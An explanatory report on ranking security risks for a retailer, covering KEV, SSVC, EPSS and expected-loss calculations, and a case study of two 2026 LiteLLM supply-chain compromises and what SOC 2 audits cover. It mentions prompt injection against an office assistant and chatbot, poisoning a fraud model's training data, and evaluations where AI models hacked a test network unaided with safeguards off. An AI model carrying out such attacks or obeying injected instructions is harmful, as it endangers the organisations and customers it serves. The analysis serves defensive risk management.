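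CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already used. US federal civilian agencies must fix each one by a due date, and many other organisations follow the list by choice. CISA added the Langflow flaw in May 2025, about four weeks after its publication. A firm with an old version of Langflow on the internet therefore no longer needs to predict whether attackers will start using the flaw.

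A flaw's absence from KEV is much weaker evidence. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) describes a larger list from the security company VulnCheck, with 4,599 exploited flaws from many sources, including KEV. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities, A Proposed Metric for Vulnerability Exploitation Probability* (Mell and Spring, 2025) describes NIST's proposed way to calculate the probability that attackers have exploited a flaw, but NIST needs industry's help to measure how well the method works.

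Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces a decision instead of a number. Carnegie Mellon University developed it in 2019, and CISA has its own version. A team answers these questions:

| Question | Possible answers | Langflow server |
|---|---|---|
| Are attackers exploiting the flaw? | No evidence, public demonstration, active | Active |
| How much control would an attacker gain? | Partial, total | Total |
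| Can an attacker automate the first stages? | No, yes | Yes |
| How much would the organisation's work and the public suffer? | Low, medium, high | High, if online orders depend on the server |

The answers lead to one of four outcomes. "Track" and "Track*" mean fixing the flaw in the normal update cycle, with closer monitoring for "Track*". "Attend" means involving supervisors and fixing it sooner. "Act", the outcome for this server, means involving the organisation's leaders and fixing it as soon as possible. The last question is the most useful for a retailer, because the answer depends on what the server does in the business.

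### How well EPSS predicts

FIRST began publishing version 5 of EPSS on 15 June 2026. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, by Empirical Security, which helps build the model, reports a test on data from 4 May. The test scores a model on how well it ranks exploited flaws above harmless ones. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. Version 5 scored 0.633, compared with 0.514 for version 4.

Outsiders' tests are less favourable to EPSS, though they all used data from before version 5. Martinuz and Ceravolo imagined a team that could examine only 5% of new flaws, 30 days after publication, and checked which flaws CISA added to KEV over the next 180 days. For flaws published between mid-March and December 2025, the top 5% by EPSS included 16 of the 40 that CISA later added. The top 5% by CVSS included five, and a random 5% would have included about two.

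For flaws from the first quarter of 2026, the EPSS list included three out of 11 and the CVSS list included four. That difference is weak evidence against EPSS, because the CVSS figure could have been anywhere from one to five, depending on which of the flaws tied at 9.8 the team picked. It is more worrying that both lists missed more than half of the flaws in each period.

Teams that wait for a high EPSS score do worse. According to Koscinski and colleagues, fewer than 20% of the exploited flaws they studied reached a score of 50% before CISA listed them. SCADA StrangeLove (2025), a security research blog, examined the 245 flaws CISA listed in 2025 and found that only about 83% had a score in time for a decision. Fixing everything with a score of at least 1% would have caught about a third. Nucleus' *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late* reports that the scores of 22 listed flaws moved 121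 times more after listing than before. Nucleus sells vulnerability management software, and 22 is a small sample, but the finding fits the others.

Checking EPSS scores against KEV can understate their accuracy, because EPSS also aims to predict exploitation of flaws that never appear in KEV. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* counts about 12,000 flaws that attackers exploit each month, far more than CISA adds to KEV in a year. A low score can also be informative, because it may still be higher than most. CVE-2025-68613, a flaw in the automation program n8n, scored 3.5% a week after publication, which put it in the top 5%. Its score had risen to 64% by day 30, and CISA added it to KEV in March 2026.

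A team can reasonably fix a flaw today because its EPSS score is high, but it shouldn't leave a flaw on an internet-facing server unfixed just because the score is low.

EPSS also doesn't directly supply the yearly probability that a budget needs. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) converts a 30-day score *p* into a yearly one with the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^(365/30), which turns 3.5% into about 35%. The paper calls this method naive because it assumes that the score stays constant all year. The yearly figure is also still the chance that attackers exploit the flaw anywhere in the world, while the retailer needs the chance that they succeed against its own server.

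### Expected loss for four systems

Three of the four systems in the next example have no published flaw to score. The retailer can instead compare the systems by expected loss, which is the yearly probability of a successful attack multiplied by the loss it would cause. All the figures here are invented.

| System | Successful attack | Yearly probability | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
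| A. Office assistant | An outsider's email makes it leak confidential files | 0.10 | $2,000,000 | $200,000 |
| B. Support chatbot | A stranger gets other customers' records from it | 0.30 | $300,000 | $90,000 |
| C. Langflow server on the internet, with CVE-2025-3248 | An intruder takes it over | 0.60 | $1,500,000 | $900,000 |
| D. Internal fraud model | Someone poisons its training data, and it approves false orders | 0.02 | $4,000,000 | $80,000 |

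System A's expected loss of $200,000 a year is an average over many hypothetical years. The retailer will lose nothing from system A in most years and $2 million in about one year in ten.

On these figures, the order is C, A, B, D. Sorting by loss alone would put D first and C third. The Langflow server is far more urgent because attackers already use its flaw and, as the Ray campaigns showed, can search the whole internet for open servers at almost no cost.

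### What each dollar avoids

The expected loss measures how bad each problem is. To choose between mitigations, the retailer also needs to know what each one would cost and achieve.

| Mitigation | Cost | Effect | Expected loss afterwards | Loss avoided | Loss avoided per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C. Patch the server and take it off the internet | $10,000 | Probability falls to 0.03 | $45,000 | $855,000 | 85.5 |
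| B. Restrict lookups to the signed-in customer's records | $20,000 | Loss falls to $100,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 | 3.0 |
| A. Limit the files the assistant can read | $120,000 | Probability falls to 0.04 | $80,000 | $120,000 | 1.0 |
| D. Check where the training data came from | $60,000 | Probability falls to 0.01 | $40,000 | $40,000 | 0.67 |

B now ranks above A. Limiting which files the assistant can access avoids twice as much loss as restricting the chatbot's lookups, but it costs six times as much because somebody has to go through years of shared folders. If the retailer has $30,000 this quarter, it should fix C and B. With $150,000, it can fix A as well.

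The chatbot's mitigation reduces the loss but not the probability, because strangers can still fool the chatbot but can no longer get other people's records. The remaining $100,000 loss comes from false refunds and the cost of investigating. Measures like this suit prompt injection because nobody can reliably prevent it.

D's mitigation costs more than it saves in the first year, but a one-off check might keep working after that. If it worked for three years, it would save $120,000, or $2 for each dollar spent. Counting three years would also raise the figures for the other three systems, so the ranking would stay the same, but D's mitigation would be worth buying.

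A combined measure such as C's is also worth splitting, because a cheap, effective step can hide an expensive one that achieves very little. Suppose patching alone costs $4,000 and cuts the probability to 0.15, which avoids $675,000. Taking the server off the internet then costs another $6,000 and avoids a further $180,000, or $30 per dollar. Here, both steps still rank above everything else on the list.

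### If the probabilities are guesses

Nobody knows these probabilities, because the retailer has never suffered most of these attacks and few firms publish theirs. Writing 0.10 in a table can make a hunch look like a measurement. A manager who wants money for a favourite project can also raise the probability of the attack it addresses until the project ranks first.

The best reply is to work out how wrong a guess would have to be to change the decision. If the patch always removes 95% of C's risk, C stays ahead of B until C's starting probability falls below about 0.02, so the estimate of 0.60 would have to be nearly 30 times too high. The retailer can fix the Langflow server this afternoon without first agreeing on the exact probability.

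A and B are closer. With the same 60% cut in probability, A's mitigation avoids 10 × *p* dollars per dollar spent, where *p* is A's starting probability. The invented prices happen to give B the same formula, so A passes B again once A's starting probability exceeds B's, which is 0.30. The retailer therefore only has to judge which attack is more likely, which people usually find easier than estimating either probability exactly.

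The order of A and D is the least certain part of the ranking. The table puts D last, but D would tie with A if its yearly probability of data poisoning were 0.03 instead of 0.02, and hardly anyone can estimate that probability precisely enough to tell the two apart.

The retailer can show this by asking several people for a low and a high estimate instead of a single figure. Suppose they give the ranges below, and each mitigation removes the same share of the risk as before.

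| System | Range of yearly probability | Loss avoided per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.20–0.90 | 28.5–128 |
| B | 0.10–0.60 | 1.0–6.0 |
| A | 0.03–0.30 | 0.3–3.0 |
| D | 0.002–0.10 | 0.07–3.3 |

C's worst result is far better than any other system's best, so it comes first wherever the true values fall within the ranges. The other three systems' ranges overlap, so the retailer should either improve its estimates, for example by testing how often the chatbot gives out a planted record, or choose between them on other grounds. The losses and the mitigations' effects are also guesses and need the same treatment.

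A team that fixes A before B has assumed something about their likelihood, even if it never writes down a probability. Others can check that assumption only if it is written down. Severity scores also involve judgement. Hellsten and colleagues describe a survey of 196 CVSS users in which people disagreed about the same flaw, and some later disagreed with their own ratings.

A harder objection is that expected loss doesn't account for whether the retailer could survive a single large loss. B and D have similar expected losses, but the retailer could survive losing $300,000 every year to B, while a single $4 million loss from D might close it. It would be sensible to spend more on preventing D's loss than its expected value alone would justify. Organisations usually handle this by setting a maximum tolerable loss and dealing separately with any system that could exceed it, perhaps by insuring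 against part of the loss.

The calculation also treats the four systems as unconnected. If the Langflow server holds a password to the customer database, an intruder on the server can get the chatbot's records as well, and C's loss should include them. Hellsten and colleagues make a related point about industrial networks, where an attacker's ability to move between systems often matters more than the severity of any one flaw. This step therefore also requires the map of what each token and password opens.

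### How coloured matrices can misorder risks

Many firms use a risk matrix instead of multiplying likelihood by impact. The matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and impact on the other, and each cell is green, amber or red. Suppose the retailer rates a probability as low if it is below 0.05 and high if it is above 0.25, and a loss as low if it is below $250,000 and high if it is above $2.5 million. It colours a cell red if one rating is high and the other is at least medium, and amber if both are medium or if one is low and the other high.

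The chatbot is then red, with a high probability and a medium loss. The office assistant is amber, with a medium probability and a medium loss, although its expected loss is more than twice the chatbot's. The Langflow server is red like the chatbot, despite having ten times the chatbot's expected loss. The fraud model is also amber, with 40% of the office assistant's expected loss.

Different boundaries would fix some of these errors and cause others, because each band groups very different numbers together. For example, yearly probabilities of 0.26 and 0.95 are both "high". The colours also leave out the cost of the mitigation, so they don't show why the chatbot should come before the office assistant.

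The matrix is quick and managers understand it, and it may be good enough to sort a hundred minor risks into rough groups. The claim that words are more honest than invented decimals is a weaker argument for it, because people still have to decide what "high" means, and two managers may agree on the word while imagining very different numbers. If the retailer keeps the matrix for meetings, it should write the ranges beside the colours and use those ranges to decide between close cases.

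### Risk scores designed for AI

Two projects try to produce scores that suit AI better than CVSS does. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures into 29 groups, drawing on more than 1,200 incidents. It starts with likelihood times impact, but uses a curve that gives extra weight to severe outcomes. It then adjusts the result for setting, applicable governance rules, technical exposure, deployment and remaining risk. Finally, it runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from their likely ranges.

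Two of these ideas address objections to the retailer's table. The curve would move the fraud model up the list because of that model's $4 million loss, and the simulation produces a range instead of a single figure. The retailer could get much of the same benefit from a spreadsheet.

However, the incidents are a poor source of probabilities. A public database records failures but not the systems that ran all year without one, so a hundred reports about chatbots could mean that chatbots are dangerous or just that they are common. The many adjustments also leave the scorer with more to guess. And a composite score isn't in dollars, so the retailer can't compare it with the price of a mitigation.

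OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which focuses on agents, starts with a CVSS score and adds features such as how freely the agent acts and which tools it can use. That should help a team compare the same flaw in a harmless assistant and in one that can make payments. An early version, 0.5, averaged the CVSS score with a total for ten such features, then adjusted the result for how far attacks had developed. A flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8 in a system with a feature total of 2 would get 5.9 before the adjustment. The Langflow server could therefore drop from critical to medium because it ran a simple, fixed task, even though an intruder could take it over just as easily.

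AIVSS also needs a CVSS score to start from, and the chatbot's general weakness to prompt injection has no published one, so the retailer would have to make one up before using the formula. For now, either scoring system could serve as a checklist of things that make an AI failure worse, but neither is a good reason to postpone a cheap fix.

### What cheaper attacks do to the estimates

Estimates of likelihood depend partly on how much effort an attack takes, and that effort is falling. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke in on every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

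Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. AISI had built the network with SpecterOps and did not deliberately leave a way in. The abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the network as threat-modelled, so its designers had already done the kind of work the retailer is doing.

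The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so customers of the public version shouldn't get the same results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The retailer therefore can't conclude that anyone with $168 can get into its systems.

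Real attackers have begun to use weaker versions of the same method. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that in late November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen the rise since September, and partly blamed cheap, capable open models. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and their tools made enough noise to be easy to detect. Three weeks earlier, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), experts had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. The evidence supports higher probabilities for the coming year, but not any particular number.

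If cheap attacks doubled the probabilities for A, B and D, the order of the mitigations would stay the same, but D's would avoid $1.33 in losses per dollar spent and pay for itself within a year. An uneven change could alter the order. A's mitigation would rank level with B's if A's probability tripled to 0.30 and B's did not change. This is conceivable because a model that can do original security research might find new ways to extract data from an office assistant, whereas strangers could already message the chatbot for free.

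The largest effect may be on the risk that remains after a fix. The figure of 0.03 for the Langflow server is based on the assumption that few intruders could reach it once it was patched and on a private network. Zero Energy is evidence against relying too much on that assumption. If the true figure were 0.15, the mitigation would still avoid $67.50 per dollar and rank first. But the server's remaining expected loss would be the largest of the four, at $225,000 instead of $45,000, and the retailer might want to pay somebody to watch the network.

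### Who accepts what remains

Suppose the retailer spends $150,000 on C, B and A and nothing on D. Its total expected loss falls from $1,270,000 to $235,000, of which $80,000 comes from D. Somebody has to accept each part of the remaining expected loss.

The person who accepts a risk should control enough money to reduce it, which is the aim of the US federal rule on authorising officials. The head of customer service could reasonably accept the chatbot's remaining risk. The fraud model needs a more senior signature because a $4 million loss would affect the whole company, even though its expected loss is the same as the office assistant's after its fix. It is safer to base signing limits on the size of the possible loss than on the expected loss.

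The retailer can add the decision to its risk register:

| Field | Entry for the fraud model |
|---|---|
| Remaining risk | Someone poisons the training data, and the model approves false orders |
| Estimate | Yearly probability 0.02, range 0.002–0.10; loss $4 million |
| Basis | Judgement of three employees; no known attempt |
| Decision | Accept for now, without the $60,000 check on the data's origin |
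| Reason | Other fixes avoid more loss per dollar this year |
| Accepted by | The chief executive, with name, signature and date |
| Expires | After six months |
| Reopen sooner if | Outsiders gain a way to add data, the check becomes cheaper, or staff find a suspicious record |

The record should include the range because a chief executive who sees only "0.02" can't know that the staff thought 0.10 was possible. It should also include the reason the retailer skipped the check. If a customer's auditor asks, the retailer can say that other fixes came first, and the auditor can test that answer against the table.

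The expiry date forces a new decision even if nobody notices a change. A year may be too long for systems that depend on a hardened network. In April 2026 AISI reported the first model to beat its small, weakly defended test network, and by November two models had beaten its hardest one. The estimate of attackers' abilities behind an acceptance signed that spring would have been out of date by November.

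## A certified company compromised twice: LiteLLM in 2026

An organisation that has ranked its own risks still has to take much of its suppliers' security on trust, and many buyers rely on certificates when choosing suppliers. LiteLLM makes a widely used AI gateway, software that routes an organisation's requests to several AI providers and stores the access keys for them. Its website advertised SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 certification, according to TechInformed. In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of the software. LiteLLM then rebuilt its release system and obtained a new SOC 2 report, but in October the rebuilt system published a third malicious version.

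### What a SOC 2 auditor tests

A SOC 2 auditor doesn't normally try to break in. The audit produces a report with an opinion, so strictly speaking nobody is "SOC 2 certified", though many companies use the phrase. One group of the AICPA's criteria, CC3, covers risk assessment:

| Criterion | What the company must do | What an auditor might ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| CC3.1 | State its objectives clearly enough to identify risks to them | Its security commitments to customers |
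| CC3.2 | Identify and analyse those risks, and decide how to manage them | A dated risk register |
| CC3.3 | Consider the possibility of fraud | Notes on how staff could abuse their access |
| CC3.4 | Identify and assess changes that could significantly affect its controls | A review of a new product or release process |

The AICPA's notes on CC3.2 mention threats, vulnerabilities and risks from suppliers, but a company doesn't have to address every point in the notes. The auditor usually reads the company's own risk assessment and checks that managers reviewed it. Auditors don't normally write a second threat model to see what the first one missed. A company that had overlooked its build system could therefore pass, unless the auditor happened to ask about it.

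For a Type II report, the auditor also tests samples of the company's work. Suppose a company made 200 releases during the period and broke its own approval rule for one of them. An auditor who checks 25 releases at random has a 12.5% chance of finding the lapse. If the company broke the rule ten times, the chance of finding at least one lapse rises to about 75%. Sampling is therefore much more likely to detect a repeated problem than a single lapse, though a single lapse may be enough for an attacker.

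For ISO/IEC 27001, the company writes a Statement of Applicability explaining why it included or left out each of the standard's 93 controls. The certification body checks the statement, samples evidence that the controls operate, and normally returns every year while the three-year certificate is valid. A buyer can learn much more from the statement than from the certificate, which gives little beyond the scope and the dates.

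### What a scope statement leaves out

A SOC 2 report can have a very narrow scope. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025) covers only the security of one named system, the Production Inspect Action Platform, as of 1 August 2025. It gives no opinion on METR's other systems or on later changes. That scope is proper, but a buyer who read only "METR has a SOC 2 report" could assume it covers far more.

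An audit can have gaps inside its scope too. A company that rents its servers or build tools can exclude the supplier's controls from the audit. The auditor then checks only how the company oversees that supplier.

The boundary is especially important for LiteLLM because it offers a hosted service, a private enterprise edition and a free package that anyone can download. An accurate report on the hosted service could leave out the computers that build the free package. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*, from September, does not specify which system or period the new report covers, so a buyer has to request the report to find out.

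### March: how a security scanner exposed the publishing keys

LiteLLM's build system, the automated jobs that test and package each new version, used a security scanner called Trivy. On 19 March, a group called TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy through one of the Trivy project's service accounts, according to Boost Security Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. The group also changed 75 of the 76 version labels on an add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub's build service.

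In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), identify three weaknesses that let the poisoned scanner, Trivy, do harm. LiteLLM hadn't pinned Trivy to one fixed version in its build system. All the build jobs shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets meant for other jobs. Those secrets included long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM, which the scanner didn't need.

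On 24 March the attackers uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI without going through LiteLLM's build system. The public source code stayed clean, so a customer who reviewed it would not have found the malware. LiteLLM's *Security Update* describes malware that searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, then sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's. Version 1.82.8 also contained a file that Python reads every time it starts, so the malware could run even in programs that didn't use LiteLLM.

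The company says the packages were live for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC before PyPI quarantined them. But it tells users to check anything they installed up to 16:00, by which time PyPI had deleted the packages. The longer window is probably a precaution, and it also allows for copies that an organisation's own servers had stored and passed on. The search scripts on the same page cover only 08:00 to 12:44, so anyone who left those times unchanged would have missed a stored copy installed at 14:00.

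LiteLLM's hosted service and its official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway, were unaffected. The image pinned its components to specific versions and didn't rely on the compromised packages. Some people at risk had never chosen LiteLLM, because another AI program they used had installed it. An AI bill of materials would have helped those people most.

Pinning alone may not be enough. A firm that pinned the Trivy add-on to a version label could still have fetched the poisoned code, because the attackers had changed what the labels pointed to. LiteLLM has since made plans to identify its build components by a digital fingerprint, which no longer matches if anyone alters the file.

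### How many organisations were exposed

The security company CloudSEK published the largest estimate on 11 August. paddo (2026), in *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies*, reports that CloudSEK found more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 build pipelines in stolen data that the attackers had left publicly accessible. Companies named in press reports include NVIDIA, Samsung and Zscaler, which had also lost data through Drift. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, writes more cautiously that the releases "may have exposed" these organisations' credentials.

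CloudSEK's count of pipelines is hard to reconcile with 40 minutes of downloads. Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* puts LiteLLM's downloads at more than 95 million a month, which averages about 88,000 every 40 minutes across all versions. CloudSEK's count is nearly five times that. Some pipelines may have installed stored copies, and the attackers may have reached others with keys stolen from the first victims. The data could also include victims of the group's other attacks. The count of 2,500 organisations is a better guide to the scale, but a company's appearance in the data doesn't prove that anyone misused its credentials.

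The estimate also came nearly five months after the attack. A company that waited for it before replacing its keys would have given the attackers all that time to use them. The retailer would need to answer the question itself on the first day, from a record of which version each system had installed and which secrets each could read.

### The accusations against Delve

Two days after the March compromise, TechCrunch reported that Delve, a company that helps others prepare for security audits, had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification work. That same month, Delve was accused of deceiving customers about how well they complied. DigitalToday describes allegations that Delve generated fake data and used auditors whose reviews were only a formality.

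Delve denies the accusations. According to TechInformed, on 20 March the company responded to an anonymous post by saying that it doesn't conduct audits or issue fake reports. It said that independent, licensed auditors issue the final reports, and that customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network. On 24 March, the day of the LiteLLM compromise, it offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. It may have done so because it was confident in its work or because its customers were putting pressure on it.

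Even if the allegations were true, they wouldn't explain how TeamPCP got in. LiteLLM might have used an unpinned scanner no matter who prepared its audit. A careful auditor could have noticed that the scanner ran in the same environment as publishing passwords, because a SOC 2 audit covers controls on access to secrets. But an auditor who sampled only the hosted service, or who checked that LiteLLM scanned its code but not what the scanner could read, would have missed the problem.

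LiteLLM's later audit is a better test of whether a different process would have prevented a breach. On 30 March, Dholakia announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would seek recertification for SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 with Vanta, a rival of Delve. LiteLLM's chief technology officer said the company would choose its own independent auditor. The new SOC 2 report was ready on 8 September, six weeks before the next compromise.

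### What LiteLLM changed after March

LiteLLM replaced its publishing credentials, deleted about 6,000 old branches (parallel copies of its code) and hired Google's Mandiant to investigate. It also set up a security group for "building threat models" and auditing the build process. Its executives evidently thought this work needed more attention, though LiteLLM may have had threat models before March and started the group to improve them.

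The company then split its build system into separate environments for two kinds of tests, for security scans, and for publishing. It began to replace stored publishing passwords with short-lived credentials. It also started signing its Docker images so users could check that an image came from LiteLLM and that nobody had altered it. LiteLLM hoped users could now "be confident that the releases you are using are safe and from us".

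LiteLLM continued its security work through the summer. In *August Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaffer report 79 security fixes in a month and the appointment of Oliver Jensen as director of security. The fixes cover access control, secrets, general hardening and limits on use. They seem mainly to concern the gateway that customers run, but the next attack came through an internal tool.

### October: from a leaked key to a signed release

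The tool was the LiteLLM Agent Platform, which let AI agents write code and propose changes to the company's GitHub repositories. On 26 May Dholakia and Jaffer, in *May Townhall Updates*, called it "our biggest bet yet". The chain of events began the next day. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, written with Jensen, describes it as follows:

1. **27 May.** Someone at LiteLLM published a configuration file in a public repository. It contained the master key to a running copy of the Agent Platform. Staff quickly spotted the mistake, replaced the file and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.
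2. **10 October.** An attacker used the key to enter the platform and took the GitHub token stored there. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full control of every repository.
3. **The following days.** The attacker added build jobs to internal repositories to collect their secrets, and so obtained the GitHub tokens of two engineers.
4. **The release system.** The attacker proposed a change that would make it fetch LiteLLM from a malicious repository. The proposal didn't get the approval it needed, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and make the change anyway.
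5. **21 October.** The attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. LiteLLM's system built, signed and published version 1.107.0 at about 11:40 UTC.

Two-step login didn't stop the attacker, just as it hadn't with Drift's tokens. But this stolen token gave access to the system that made software for other companies, so the damage could spread much further.

Outside evidence supports part of the timeline. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain Attack*, reports that jobs designed to steal secrets ran in LiteLLM's GitHub repository 11 days before the release, which matches the timeline's date of 10 October. Zanki works for Socket, which sells protection against such attacks. If the finding is right, an alert about unfamiliar build jobs could have exposed the intruder during those 11 days.

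LiteLLM learned of the malicious release shortly before 13:00. PyPI stopped distributing it by 13:23, but the Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. LiteLLM's *17 posts tagged with "incident-report"* reports that customers on the private enterprise edition weren't affected.

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz, a security company owned by Google, estimated about 49,000 downloads of the release. One company can download a package hundreds of times through automated builds, so there could be far fewer victims than downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals do this to use expensive models at the victim's expense. By 26 October, no organisation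 had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

Wiz's figure of 49,000 downloads over the 103 minutes on PyPI also gives a rough check on the March estimate. At that rate, about 476 a minute, the March versions would have had about 19,000 downloads in 40 minutes, which makes 434,000 directly infected pipelines look even less likely.

### Why the March measures didn't stop it

LiteLLM itself accepts that its hardening after March didn't prevent the October attack. Wang's account makes it possible to compare the main measures with what the attacker did:

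| Measure after March | Attack it addresses | What happened in October |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions of outside tools | A supplier's tool turns malicious | The attacker didn't need an outside tool |
| Separate build environments | One job reads another job's secrets | The attacker added new jobs to collect secrets |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Someone steals a publishing password | LiteLLM's own system published the release |
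| Signatures | Someone publishes or alters a file outside LiteLLM's system | The system signed the malicious version |

These were sensible responses to the March attack. For example, a signature would have helped users spot a Docker image made outside LiteLLM's system. But a signature only proves which system made a file, so if an attacker controls what goes into that system, users get malicious software with a valid signature.

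To guard against stolen accounts, LiteLLM normally required a special account, tied to a physical device in the office, to approve each release. That week the company had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, but thinks the attacker preferred the engineers' tokens because they were less likely to attract attention.

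The relaxed rule is still worth a row in a threat model. Under CC3.4, the criterion on changes, a company should ask what a temporary exception makes possible and when it will end. It should ask the same about connecting a new agent platform to GitHub. The SOC 2 auditor couldn't have examined the October exception because LiteLLM had received its report six weeks earlier.

LiteLLM has since replaced its signing key, and in November it began signing releases without a stored key, which leaves attackers one less secret to steal. This change probably wouldn't have stopped the October release, because the attacker signed it with LiteLLM's own system and didn't need to steal the key. By late November, LiteLLM had also published a post about help from Trail of Bits, a security testing firm, with further fixes to come.

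### The route that needed a row

The owner's GitHub token on the Agent Platform was the asset that most needed attention. It could be used to change everything LiteLLM released, but Wang calls the platform "experimental", and a team might well leave an experiment out of an inventory of important systems. The platform needed permission only to propose changes to certain repositories, and LiteLLM could have given it a separate account with only that permission. ETSI's provision on permissions would require this of a firm claiming to meet the European standard.

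The route, traced the same way as Drift's tokens, has four steps: the master key opens the Agent Platform, the platform holds the owner's token, the token controls the release system, and the release system reaches customers' computers. A threat model that covered only the release system's own passwords would miss the first two steps, which would be more likely to be found by listing everyone and everything with owner access to GitHub.

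Wang's account doesn't show whether LiteLLM's threat models included this route. The company may have listed the platform but misjudged the risk, or known about the token and planned to replace it. It did know about the leaked key, because staff had marked it for cancellation. Part of the failure was therefore that nobody finished cancelling the key, which a better list of threats wouldn't have fixed.

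A risk register could have led LiteLLM to cancel the leaked key before the attacker used it. An entry for the key would have named the person who had to cancel it, set a same-day deadline, and stayed open until somebody tested that the old key no longer worked. The key remained valid for 136 days before the attacker used it. Replacing it in May might have caused a few hours of inconvenience, whereas in October LiteLLM had to remove almost every member from its GitHub organisation and replace every token it used.

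### What a buyer can conclude from a certificate

LiteLLM's defenders can fairly reply that certificates and SOC 2 reports do not rule out a breach. An auditor gives reasonable assurance about certain controls over a certain period, and an attacker may still get around them. LiteLLM could have had a competent audit, met every criterion and still failed to cancel one key. Two compromises at one company also can't show whether audited companies suffer fewer attacks than others. Answering that would require comparing many audited companies with many unaudited ones.

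But buyers have good reason to expect more than paperwork. Risk assessment is one of the SOC 2 criteria, and suppliers present their reports as proof that they take security seriously. LLM Gateway, a rival, tells customers that prompts and keys flow through its product, and calls its SOC 2 report "third-party evidence" that it treats this as a position of trust. LiteLLM offers its own report to security teams reviewing suppliers. A buyer reading this offer could easily believe that an outsider has examined the main ways an attacker could use the gateway against its customers.

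Buyers infer too much from a SOC 2 report, and suppliers do little to correct them. The report is reasonable evidence that a company assesses its risks in some organised way, but not that anyone considered a particular route of attack, such as an agent tool with control over releases, unless it describes that route. The people most exposed in both attacks had little chance to read the report, because they had downloaded a free package without any supplier review.

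LiteLLM's short public statements give buyers limited information about its security. In late November, its *Data Privacy and Security* page listed SOC 2 Type II but no ISO 27001 certificate, although the company had announced in March that it would renew both. The omission doesn't prove that the certificate has lapsed, so a buyer who needs it should ask. The page also reports that a scan of LiteLLM's Docker images found no serious vulnerabilities, but such scans look only for known flaws and may well miss malware that an attacker has just added.

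If the retailer wanted to run its chatbot through LiteLLM, it could ask for more specific answers:

- Does the audit cover the system that builds and publishes the version the retailer would install?
- Which people, tools and tokens can change that system or switch off its approval rules?
- Did the auditor find any exceptions, and what has LiteLLM changed since the audit period ended?
- When did somebody last check that every leaked or retired key had stopped working?

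A supplier may withhold details that would help an attacker, but it can usually say how it checks them and when it last did.

The retailer can also protect itself without any answers from LiteLLM. Waiting a day before installing each new version would have avoided all three malicious releases, since each was available for less than three hours. LiteLLM planned a similar delay for the components it uses. The delay would also hold back urgent security fixes by a day, so the retailer would need a quick way to approve exceptions. The retailer could also let its gateway contact only the AI providers it uses, which would have blocked the address that received stolen data in March. Neither measure appears on a supplier's certificate, and the retailer would only know to apply them if its inventory recorded that the chatbot used LiteLLM.
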